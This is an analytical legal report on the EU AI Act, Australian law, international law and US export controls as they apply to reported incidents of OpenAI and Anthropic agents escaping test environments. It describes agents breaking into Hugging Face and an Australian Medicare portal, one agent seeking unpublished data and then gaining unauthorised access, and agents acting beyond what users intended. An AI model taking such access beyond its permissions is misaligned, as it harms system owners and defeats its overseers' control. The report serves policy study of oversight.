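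In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reports that Virkkunen described the questions on 9 October. They covered external evaluation, monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. She said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, but named no companies. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

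Both companies had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which the office judged insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission sought more detail about the breaches and about whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU, so the documents probably lacked detail on these points. A formal request lets the AI Office, rather than the developer, choose which questions to cover, and the developer can be fined for a misleading answer.

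Stanciuc says the AI Office sent its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, while Mätzler says August. The office may have sent the two companies a second, more specific set of questions in October, or the public may only have learned of the first set then. Mätzler's date is probably the better one for the first set.

The Commission has sounded confident in public. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control and that the Act was "fully enforced". He also mentioned a possible recall, which *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes as a first in connection with specific incidents. On 9 October the Commission held a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

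The Commission has been more cautious in its formal steps. In early December it said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open that month or in January.

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU, so the Commission may ask how they manage the risks of those models, even before it settles the Act's scope. Fining the companies over the two break-ins would be harder, because both happened during testing.

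### Does the research exemption cover the break-ins?

Article 2(8) exempts any research, testing or development activity on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model when its agents broke into Hugging Face. If the exemption covers everything that happens in such a test, the Act did not apply to the break-in.

Küsters, of the Centre for European Policy (cep), a German think tank, has essentially the same reading. He adds that the Article 55(1)(c) duty to report serious incidents binds only providers of models already on the market. He therefore thinks the Act's reporting rules probably do not cover what he calls the most consequential AI security incident to date.

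Küsters considers this gap structural, because developers run their most demanding tests before release. In aviation, by contrast, independent investigators also examine crashes of test flights. He wants the Commission to clarify how developers should report serious incidents during pre-release tests, so that the public does not have to rely on companies voluntarily disclosing them at conferences.

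The Act's wording mostly supports him. Recital 25 extends the exemption to "product-oriented" testing, so a developer does not lose it by testing a model it plans to sell. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. On a strict reading, Article 55 did not yet cover the model that OpenAI was testing.

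Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the agents' escape to live systems probably does not count as such testing. The Act defines it as temporary testing of a system outside the laboratory to gather data and check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A trial of a driverless bus on a public road would fit this definition. Nobody at OpenAI planned to gather such data on Hugging Face's servers.

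#### Apollo's reading

Pistillo wrote Apollo's memorandum before the incidents, and it deals with a slightly different problem. Developers often let their own staff use a model long before customers can. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Pistillo argues that this internal use is already a deployment and ends the exemption for testing.

If a developer's employees in Dublin use an internal system, the developer may have put it into service in the Union for its own use. If the system runs in California and only its results reach Dublin, the output rule may apply instead. Pistillo acknowledges that these points remain open. Article 2(6) separately exempts systems and models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development.

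Apollo's memorandum and cep's reading both put testing before internal deployment outside the Act. Both would therefore exempt OpenAI's test if it was evaluating a model that nobody yet used for work. If its engineers already relied on the model for their daily programming, Apollo's reading would end the exemption, while cep's would continue it until the model reached the market.

Even then, Apollo's arguments about own use and output lead first to the rules for systems. To apply Article 55, the Commission would have to treat the internal model as if it were on the market. Recital 97 offers some support for this, saying that the model rules should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This may imply that the rules do apply to an internal model that a developer needs to provide its commercial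 service. But a recital helps interpret the law and cannot create a duty on its own.

#### How the Commission could get around the exemption

Bloomberg's sources described another approach, in which the incidents would count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A case on those lines might go like this:

1. OpenAI sells models with systemic risk in the EU.
2. Article 55 requires it to assess and reduce the risks of those models, including risks from their development.
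3. OpenAI uses the same methods to contain and monitor the models it sells and the models it is testing.
4. The break-in showed that these methods were inadequate.
5. Therefore OpenAI broke its duty for the models it sells.

In this version, the break-in is evidence of a breach rather than the breach itself, so it matters less whether Article 2(8) exempts the test. Article 55 supports the second step because it names development alongside sale and use. According to the legal publisher Lexis+, the Commission also recognises in a question-and-answer paper that some duties for model providers relate to the development stage.

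The third step is the weakest because OpenAI had reduced some safeguards for the test and could reply that it protects its commercial models differently. The Commission would then have to show that the part that failed, such as the monitoring, was the same in the test and for the commercial models. The answers to its questions about security and monitoring could provide that evidence.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models would help the Commission somewhat. Under this voluntary code, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, developers promise to assess systemic risk throughout a model's life, including before release, and to continue development only if they judge the risk acceptable. The Commission can use these promises to show what a careful developer does. But the Digital Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", so signing one cannot bring an exempt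 activity under the Act.

Timing is another obstacle. The article on fines began to apply on 2 August 2026, after OpenAI had disclosed the break-in. The company could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for what happened before then. The Commission would have a stronger case for fining a failure that continued after that date, such as an inadequate risk assessment that OpenAI did not correct.

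On the narrow question of reporting an incident with an unreleased model, cep has the better argument. The risk-management argument is plausible, but no court has tested it, and it would require much more evidence than an agent's escape.

#### Why Anthropic's case may differ

Article 2(8) exempts testing only before a model's release. If Anthropic was testing a Claude model that Europeans could already buy, Article 55 would apply instead. So the Commission needs to know which version was on sale in the EU at the time. In September it declined to say which versions were available there, according to Cornelißen.

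Anthropic might still not have had a duty to report. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as serious harm to health or property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A short intrusion that caused no lasting damage might not qualify. The duties to assess and reduce risks would apply either way.

### If the facts were different

The Act's model rules would probably not apply to a model that a developer uses only inside its California laboratory and never sells, even if the model broke into a hospital in Madrid and did serious damage. Spain could still use its criminal law, and the hospital could sue. If the developer sells other models in the EU, the Commission could also ask about those models.

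Perversely, a careful developer may keep its most dangerous model off the market because it is dangerous, and so keep it outside the Act's model rules. This incentive has some benefit, since holding back a model also protects people from its misuse, but the Act then places few requirements on how securely the developer keeps it.

If the developer improves the model and sells the new version in the EU six months after the intrusion, Article 55 applies to that version. The AI Office could reject a risk assessment that ignored the hospital and ask for records of the earlier test. If the developer appeared to be breaking the Act, the Office could temporarily keep the new version off the market. The developer might have ignored such questions while the model was in the laboratory, but that would be much harder once the launch date depended on its answers.

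It is less clear whether the AI Office could also punish the original escape. It would have a stronger case if the tested and sold versions counted as one model at different stages of its life, which is how the Code of Practice approaches risk. A developer that had retrained and renamed the model would argue that they were two separate models. Small updates should not allow a company to erase a model's history, but at some point a successor is a different model, and Article 2(8) does not define that point.

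Finally, suppose the hospital is in Toronto and the model is on sale in the EU. The Act still applies, because its scope depends on where the model is sold, not on where the victim is. The Commission would have to connect the event to risks in the Union, but a model that can break into a hospital in Toronto can probably also break into hospitals in the EU.

The Commission's reported question about victims based in the EU therefore matters more to the seriousness of the case than to the Commission's authority over OpenAI and Anthropic. Hugging Face would be an awkward example of an EU-based victim, as it is an American company with French founders and an office in Paris.

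### Who does what inside the EU

The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, acting through the AI Office. A French or German authority cannot open its own case against Anthropic under the rules for these models. This spares developers 27 separate investigations of one model and prevents the kind of overlap Indian banks face when they report an intrusion. Responsibility for AI systems is more divided.

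| Body | Main task under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| AI Office | General-purpose models; most systems whose developer also made the underlying model; systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines |
| National authorities | Most other AI systems |
| Financial supervisors | High-risk AI systems that banks and insurers provide or use in their financial services |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | AI systems used by EU institutions |
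| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | No enforcement task; it supports the Commission with expertise |

The Digital Omnibus extended the AI Office's authority to systems that one company builds on a model made by another company in the same group, so a group can no longer change its supervisor by moving the system to a subsidiary. The Omnibus left several kinds of system with national authorities, including AI for critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the courts, and certain systems that financial institutions provide.

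Suppose a German bank uses Claude to build a tool that decides who gets a loan. The AI Office supervises Anthropic, which developed the model, while the German financial supervisor oversees the bank, which is the provider of the finished system. If the tool starts rejecting good applicants after Anthropic updates the model, the financial supervisor can deal with the bank but has no power under the Act to make Anthropic reverse the update.

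Once the high-risk rules apply, the supervisor can ask the AI Office for information it cannot obtain about the model. The office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. This division of work is reasonable if both bodies agree on whether the fault lies in the model or in the bank's software. They may well disagree, because the same error can come from either.

If the bank's staff use Anthropic's own chatbot instead, the AI Office supervises Anthropic for both the model and the system, while national authorities still supervise the bank as a deployer. A national authority that suspects Anthropic of breaking the rules for systems can ask the AI Office to act, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. That wait may be acceptable for a complaint about poor labelling but is very slow for a security problem.

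The AI Office gained strong inspection powers over the systems it supervises. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records and seal rooms, with help from the police if someone obstructs them. But they can only enter premises in the Union, so they could search an office in Dublin but not a laboratory in San Francisco. The Office has to rely on a foreign developer to hand over whatever it keeps in its home country.

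#### ENISA and Claude Mythos Preview

ENISA was not among the partners that Anthropic named when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic later offered the agency access, according to Agence Europe. ENISA had no power to demand access, and neither did the AI Office until August. For the first months, the EU's access to the model that most worried its officials therefore depended on Anthropic's consent.

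Since 2 August the Commission can order access to a general-purpose model for an evaluation under the Act. ENISA does not have this power, so it still needs the developer's agreement or a role in the Commission's work. Both have good reasons to study the same model, because the Commission's AI Office has to judge whether the developer controls the risks and ENISA wants to know which attacks defenders should prepare for.

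When the AI Office investigates a system under its new powers, it can use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act. If it discovered that a system could break into a common type of bank software, a strict reading of this rule could make it hesitate to share the details for a general security warning. The Commission could reduce this problem by agreeing on a procedure with ENISA in advance.

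Staff numbers also limit the AI Office. After Mythos was announced, the Commission said that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, Agence Europe reported. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people in late July. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, joined the office as lead scientific adviser.

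The evaluation unit may have to examine models from several large developers at once, and each developer can release a new version before the unit has finished examining the last one. The right to inspect a model's weights is of little use without people who know how to test them. The Digital Omnibus says the AI Office shall receive adequate resources, but it leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget procedure.

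## When a foreign developer's agent breaks into a domestic system

In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government website. Australia had no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so officials had to rely on laws written for human hackers and the organisations they attack. Under those laws, it was unclear who had committed the break-in or whether OpenAI had to report it.

### The Medicare portal

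Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs it, also operates a website for Medicare statistics. OpenAI's research team asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and then gained access to the Medicare statistics website.

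*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) also gives the date of the report to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber agency. The table uses Australian eastern time.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m., when it is still 18 June in California |
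| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre receives a report |
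| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, in New York, makes the incident public |
| 29 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |
| 6 October | OpenAI and Anthropic testify before a parliamentary committee |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations and announces plans for an AI safety regulator |

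OpenAI's email said the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company had found no evidence that it reached patient records, other personal information or passwords. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) describes the portal as containing private information. Albanese said it held non-sensitive information, which seems more likely for a statistics site. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that in September he also said there was no evidence the agent had reached personal information, but that the ASD was still investigating. By November he was calling the direct effects minor.

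Other sites besides the portal were affected. At the October hearing, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed non-public data on at least five federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which agents did things their users had not intended.

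OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It took almost eight weeks to notice the break-in and another four to write to anyone. But after its email arrived at Services Australia, the news took another nine days to reach the officials who coordinate the national response. The email described a "security vulnerability", and the agency's staff handled it as one, checking the flaw and starting repairs. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) later led a review with Services Australia, the ASD, the coordinator, the AI Safety Institute and the government's Office of AI. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found that the government had well-tested procedures for malicious attacks, but they were not designed to recognise a new kind of incident.

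In Australia, only one agency got the message, and it did not see why the others needed it. An Indian bank risks a different failure, since it may have to send similar reports to several agencies within hours.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the committee that the company had waited to learn more of the facts, but that he now thought it better to warn people with partial information. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports him saying that OpenAI's staff had seen the matter as technical and had looked for technical counterparts. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the company's email. Anthropic said it had looked for similar cases involving Australian government systems and found none.

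Kwon travelled from the United States for the hearing. A few days earlier, both companies had declined to send executives to a Senate hearing because of the short notice, and the Senate eventually cancelled it. Australia's parliament has little practical power to compel an executive who stays in California to appear.

### Does Australian criminal law apply?

Australia's main computer offences are in Part 10.7 of its federal Criminal Code. AustLII's *Computer-Based Crime* explains that the drafters made them technology-neutral, so they do not depend on the tool someone uses to break in. They also cover conduct entirely outside Australia if its result, such as unauthorised access to a server, occurs in Australia. This is a broad form of territorial jurisdiction, much like the one Turkey relied on in the *Lotus* case, and few governments would object to its use against hacking.

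Prosecuting a foreign company for conduct wholly abroad requires the Attorney-General's consent, so a minister can weigh the damage to relations with the company's home country before a case begins. The states have their own computer offences (Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026), so a break-in at a state government's website might also be a matter for that state's police.

### Who intended the access?

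Section 478.1 of the Code most closely matches what happened. A prosecutor must prove that a person caused unauthorised access to data behind an access control, intended to cause that access, and knew it was unauthorised.

Proving that someone caused the access may be possible, because the Code requires only that a person's conduct contributed substantially to it. The researcher arguably met that test by starting the agent. Intent seems harder to prove, because the researcher apparently wanted information about medical spending and did not ask for a break-in. The agent did pursue the access, but a court cannot convict it because it is not a person. The law firm Sparke Helmore, writing about the earlier break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models, also thought that intent would be difficult to prove if a model acts of its own accord.

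Another offence, in section 477.2, covers unauthorised changes to data, and the agent's test file counts as a change. Recklessness about the harm is enough, meaning that the person knew of a substantial risk and took it without justification. But a person must still know that the change is unauthorised, and a small test file probably did no harm.

A prosecutor could instead try to show that OpenAI itself had the necessary intent. The Code attributes intention to a company that authorised or permitted an offence, even tacitly. One way to prove this is to show that the company's culture tolerated breaches of the law or that the company failed to build a culture of compliance. OpenAI let an agent use the internet without the usual safeguards and then overlooked a break-in for almost eight weeks. That looks more like carelessness than tolerance of crime, though a prosecutor with access to internal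 messages might find something worse. The provision also assumes that an employee or another person acting for the company committed the physical part of the offence, and a court might not accept that starting a research task was enough.

Slightly different facts could change the answer. If the researcher had told the agent to get the unpublished figures by any means, a court could more easily find that a person intended the access. The answer could also change if OpenAI had run the same agent again after 12 August with no new precautions, because under the Code people also intend a result if they know it will happen in the ordinary course of events. One break-in among a huge number of runs would not make another certain enough to meet that test, but after dozens of break-ins the company would find it hard to claim that it had not expected the next one.

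In September Albanese asked for urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). When a journalist asked Albanese whether this was because OpenAI had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. The most likely explanation is the lack of intent, but the government has not confirmed this.

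#### An offence of failing to prevent harm

The review recommended that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company responsible for developing an AI model that engaged in harmful conduct would commit the offence if the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The prosecutor would no longer have to prove that anyone intended the break-in. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cybersecurity, compared a model to a gun and said nobody should be able to argue they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

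Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery, in force since 2024. A company is liable if someone working for it bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. In a bribery case a person has still committed a crime, but an escaped agent may have acted without any human offender, so parliament would have to define what counts as harmful conduct. Reading a settings file on a statistics server might or might not qualify. Albanese gave no direct answer when asked whether the Medicare incident would have breached the proposed laws.

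The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable, because he thinks it is almost impossible to fine such wealthy companies enough. But a country normally extradites people only for conduct that is also a crime under its own law. If the United States has no matching offence, an executive could avoid an Australian trial by staying there.

### Getting evidence from an American company

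Whatever the offence, investigators would need OpenAI's records to learn what the researcher typed, who decided to run the agent without the usual safeguards, and what staff knew in August. OpenAI offered Services Australia supporting evidence in its first email, and the review called its cooperation since then constructive. That may be enough for repairing a website, but investigators building a criminal case against OpenAI could not rely on the company to choose which documents they see.

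Australian police would normally compel disclosure by asking the US Justice Department for help under a treaty between the two countries, and an American court would order OpenAI to hand over the records. This can take many months. Since January 2024 a second agreement, under an American law called the CLOUD Act, has let Australian authorities send some orders directly to American service providers, for example to get the ChatGPT records of an Australian criminal who used it to plan a robbery. The agreement would hardly help in a case against OpenAI itself, because Australia may not use it to target American companies. It also covers only offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and the maximum under section 478.1 is two.

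The volume of records is another obstacle. OpenAI said in the autumn that it was searching about 50 petabytes of data for incidents of this kind, using its own models and around 7,000 dedicated processors, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. Police who obtained a complete copy could not search it without similar resources or the company's help.

#### The cybercrime conventions

The Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty, is the main international agreement on computer crime. About 80 countries belong to it, including Australia and the United States but not India, China or Russia. Members must make it a crime to enter a computer system intentionally and without right. The Australian offences follow this model, so joining the convention does not solve the problem of intent. The convention also requires members to hold companies liable, including when poor supervision makes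 an offence possible, but only if a human under the company's authority commits the offence.

The convention requires each member to establish jurisdiction over offences committed on its territory and, in some circumstances, over offences its nationals commit abroad. If several members claim the same case, they must consult each other where appropriate, but the convention does not rank their claims.

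Its rules on evidence are more useful. One member can ask another to have a company preserve data for at least 60 days while the first prepares a formal request. Every member is supposed to have a contact point available day and night. Nobody in Australia knew of this break-in for nearly three months, and after such a delay, quick preservation helps only if the developer still has the records. A member may also refuse to hand over the data if it thinks this would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests.

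The UN General Assembly adopted a second treaty, the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, in December 2024. It gained 72 signatories at its opening ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, including Australia but not the United States. The treaty needs 40 ratifications to take effect and was far from reaching them in early 2026. It also defines illegal access as intentional. Unlike the Budapest Convention, it expressly allows a member to claim jurisdiction over an offence against the state itself, which would cover a break-in at a government portal. It also provides for members to share electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Human rights groups objected that this could help repressive governments pursue their critics. The treaty would not give Australia a right to evidence from OpenAI while the United States stays out of it.

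### Did OpenAI have to tell anyone?

Australia already imposed several duties to report cyber incidents. *personal submission 1*, published by the Department of Home Affairs, gives the reporting deadlines for critical infrastructure, and the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 28, 2024-25* covers ransom payments.

| Duty | Who must report | Deadline | Why it probably did not bind OpenAI |
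|---|---|---|---|
| Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 | Those responsible for critical infrastructure, such as power or payment systems | 12 hours for a significant impact, 72 hours for a lesser one | OpenAI did not run the portal |
| Cyber Security Act 2024 | Businesses that pay a ransom after an attack | 72 hours after payment | Nobody paid a ransom |
| Privacy Act 1988 | Organisations that hold personal information and suffer a serious data breach | As soon as practicable after establishing the breach | No personal information is known to be involved, and OpenAI was not the body holding the portal's data |

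These laws place the duty to report on the victim or on whoever runs the damaged system, which makes sense because intruders do not normally report their own break-ins. But a developer whose agent has broken in by accident may know about it before the victim does, and may be willing to report it.

Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, warned that AI companies calling for new rules may not know how far existing rules apply to them. She was speaking about cybersecurity frameworks in general and did not identify a duty that OpenAI had broken by waiting. OpenAI therefore probably had no duty under Australian law to notify the government, and no law specified an agency for it to notify.

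Reporting duties elsewhere would not have filled the gap. The EU AI Act's reporting duty probably does not apply before a model is released. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days. It defines these incidents narrowly, mostly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, and does not require developers to inform foreign governments. No AI treaty matches the convention that governments agreed on after the Chernobyl disaster, which requires a state to promptly notify other countries that could be affected by a nuclear accident.

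#### The planned reporting rule

The review recommended that Australia "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour as well as break-ins by agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the proposals contain no reporting rule or start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a new regulator could then impose "significant penalties" on companies that fail to notify the government quickly, refuse independent checks of their models, or neglect security. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome mandatory reporting.

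Under a 72-hour deadline running from 12 August, the Australian government would have learned of the incident almost four weeks earlier. The deadline would not have helped in the eight weeks before 12 August, because OpenAI did not yet know. If the deadline starts when a developer learns of an incident, a company that monitors its agents badly will have less to report than a careful one. A reporting rule therefore also needs a duty to monitor. The government's list of possible obligations includes security controls at every stage of development and the management of serious risks, which could cover monitoring.

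Developers will also ask what the government may do with their reports. Under the Cyber Security Act, officials may make only limited use of information that the victim of an attack gives the National Cyber Security Coordinator, so that companies can ask for help without handing over evidence against themselves. The review recommends that officials explore similar protection for AI developers. This could conflict with its proposal for a new criminal offence, since the developer's own report may be the first and best evidence that it failed to take reasonable steps. The law could bar prosecutors from using the report itself but let them use logs and emails they obtain separately. Without some protection, a developer that finds a minor break-in nobody else has noticed has a strong reason not to report it.

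A penalty also has to be collectable. The review advised the government to keep encouraging frontier developers to set up research, training and safety work in Australia to "maximise leverage" over them. Data centre approvals are another source of leverage. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that the incident had already intensified scrutiny of these approvals.

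### Is the home state responsible?

Australia might also turn to the American government. Under the rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible only for acts that are attributable to it and breach its international obligations. The acts of its ministries, army and police are attributable to it, as are those of a private company that exercises governmental powers or acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Supervising a company or buying its products is not enough. Nothing suggests that the US government had any part in OpenAI's research on medical spending, so the break-in was not attributable to the United States under these rules.

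A state may nevertheless have a duty to stop people from using its territory to harm other countries. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used to violate the rights of other states. British warships had hit mines in Albanian waters. The court did not establish who had laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them and had given no warning. Lawyers call this duty due diligence, and it requires reasonable effort but not success.

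The *Trail Smelter* arbitration is an even closer parallel because it involved a private company. Fumes from a smelter in British Columbia damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. In 1941 the tribunal held Canada responsible and ordered limits on the smelter's emissions. But Canada had agreed to the arbitration, and the tribunal required serious consequences and clear and convincing evidence of the harm. The smelter polluted continuously for years, while the agent's access to the Medicare portal ended before any government knew about it.

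How much due diligence would demand of the United States depends on the version of the duty:

- On a narrow view, a state must act once it knows that someone on its territory is causing serious harm abroad and it can stop it. The United States would have had to stop an attack still in progress, but not one that OpenAI discovered weeks later.
- On a broad view, a state must also take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. This could mean requiring developers to seal their test environments and to notify foreign victims.

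Australia's published position is close to the narrow view. Australia holds that a state should take reasonable steps to end wrongful cyber activity from its territory if it is aware of the activity and able to end it, but that no state can be expected to prevent all misuse of its networks. Australia would therefore have trouble accusing the United States of a breach in this case, even under its own standard.

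Governments disagree about whether any such duty is binding in cyberspace. France, Germany and the Netherlands have said that it is. Britain and Israel have doubted it, and the United States has not accepted it. In 2015 a group of UN experts, including Americans and Russians, listed the idea as a voluntary norm, which sceptics take as a sign that it was not yet law. Sceptics also object that a government that had to know what leaves its networks might have to watch all of them, and that one that missed an attack could face retaliation from the victim. Countries that host much of the world's computing would carry most of the burden.

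The objection to monitoring is reasonable for ordinary internet traffic. It is weaker for frontier AI, because a home state has only a handful of developers to supervise and could require them to keep logs without reading anyone's private messages.

### Suing in the home state's courts

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so California does not have to argue about whether its law reaches the company or how to collect a judgment.

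An affected state can also sue in American courts. In 1978 the US Supreme Court allowed India and other governments to sue Pfizer under American competition law. In a case like the Medicare break-in, a civil suit would have three advantages over a prosecution in Australia. In a negligence claim, Australia would have to prove a lack of reasonable care rather than intent. Each side could demand the other's relevant documents and question its employees under oath. And if Australia won, it could enforce the judgment where the company keeps its money.

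The main drawback of suing is that Australia lost very little. Negligence claims generally compensate for damage, and checking and repairing a statistics portal would probably cost less than the legal fees. The American computer crime statute also allows victims to sue, but it mostly requires intentional access, which is the same problem that Australian prosecutors faced. OpenAI could also argue that it owed no duty of care to a website owner it had no dealings with, or that an Australian court should hear the case. If a break-in shut down a hospital, the damages would be large enough to justify the expense of litigating these questions.

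California's suit could help foreign governments even though they are not parties to it. If the court orders OpenAI to contain its agents better, Australian websites would benefit as much as Californian ones. Documents that become public could show what the company knew about its agents in the summer of 2026. A finding that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable would not bind an Australian judge, but it would make it harder for OpenAI to argue that a later break-in was unforeseeable.

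Australia would have no control over the California case. California's attorney general represents Californians and may settle on terms that do nothing for foreign victims, such as a payment to the state. The case may also take years, while the company whose agents entered the Australian sites was releasing new models every few months.

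## When the developer's home state controls access

California's suit against OpenAI seeks to hold a developer responsible after a break-in. A developer's home state can also decide beforehand who may use a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models from all foreigners, and within hours no customer in any country could use them. The department relied on US export control law, which requires permission before technology goes to foreign countries or persons.

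### How export law reaches a model on a server

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations cover goods such as chips and machine tools, as well as software and "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

The deemed-export rule applies when someone in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign person, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. For example, if an Indian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco opens a controlled chip design, the regulations treat this as an export to India, although the file never left California. American citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons, so an Indian colleague with a green card may open the same file freely.

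A model that runs in a data centre fits these rules badly, because a customer in Mumbai sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the model itself. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things that the government might try to control:

- **The weights.** These are clearly technology, but they stay on the developer's servers. Controlling them would affect foreign engineers who work on the model, not ordinary customers.
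- **Dangerous outputs.** An answer that contains a working exploit might count as information necessary for developing controlled hacking tools. An answer about a holiday in Goa would not.
- **Access to the running model.** This covers every question from every foreigner, however harmless.

The June order applied to access, which has the weakest legal support of the three. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client note, cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought BIS had none. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* says the bill could also cover access to AI models, depending on its final wording.

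The department's best reply is that a foreign company that asks enough questions can copy some of what a model can do through distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. Access may therefore gradually give away the technology. Harvard Law Review responds that the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient expert can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, it argues, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat with a model a controlled release. The comparison is less convincing for a rival laboratory that sends millions of questions, but the order was not limited to rival laboratories.

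BIS could act without settling these questions because an "is informed" letter lets it tell a single company, in confidence and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. The bureau had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic cited a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Neither ground explains why civilian use in a country such as Portugal should require a licence.

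### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for cyber defenders.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes its main terms. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever that person was. This included Anthropic's foreign employees, so the requirement could have kept some of the people best able to repair the model from working on it. It would last "until further notice".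 Lutnick did not say why the requirement was necessary, but he threatened criminal and civil penalties for violating it.

Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have solved this, because an address in Chicago does not show whether a user is American. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order still allowed to use them. Its other models stayed available.

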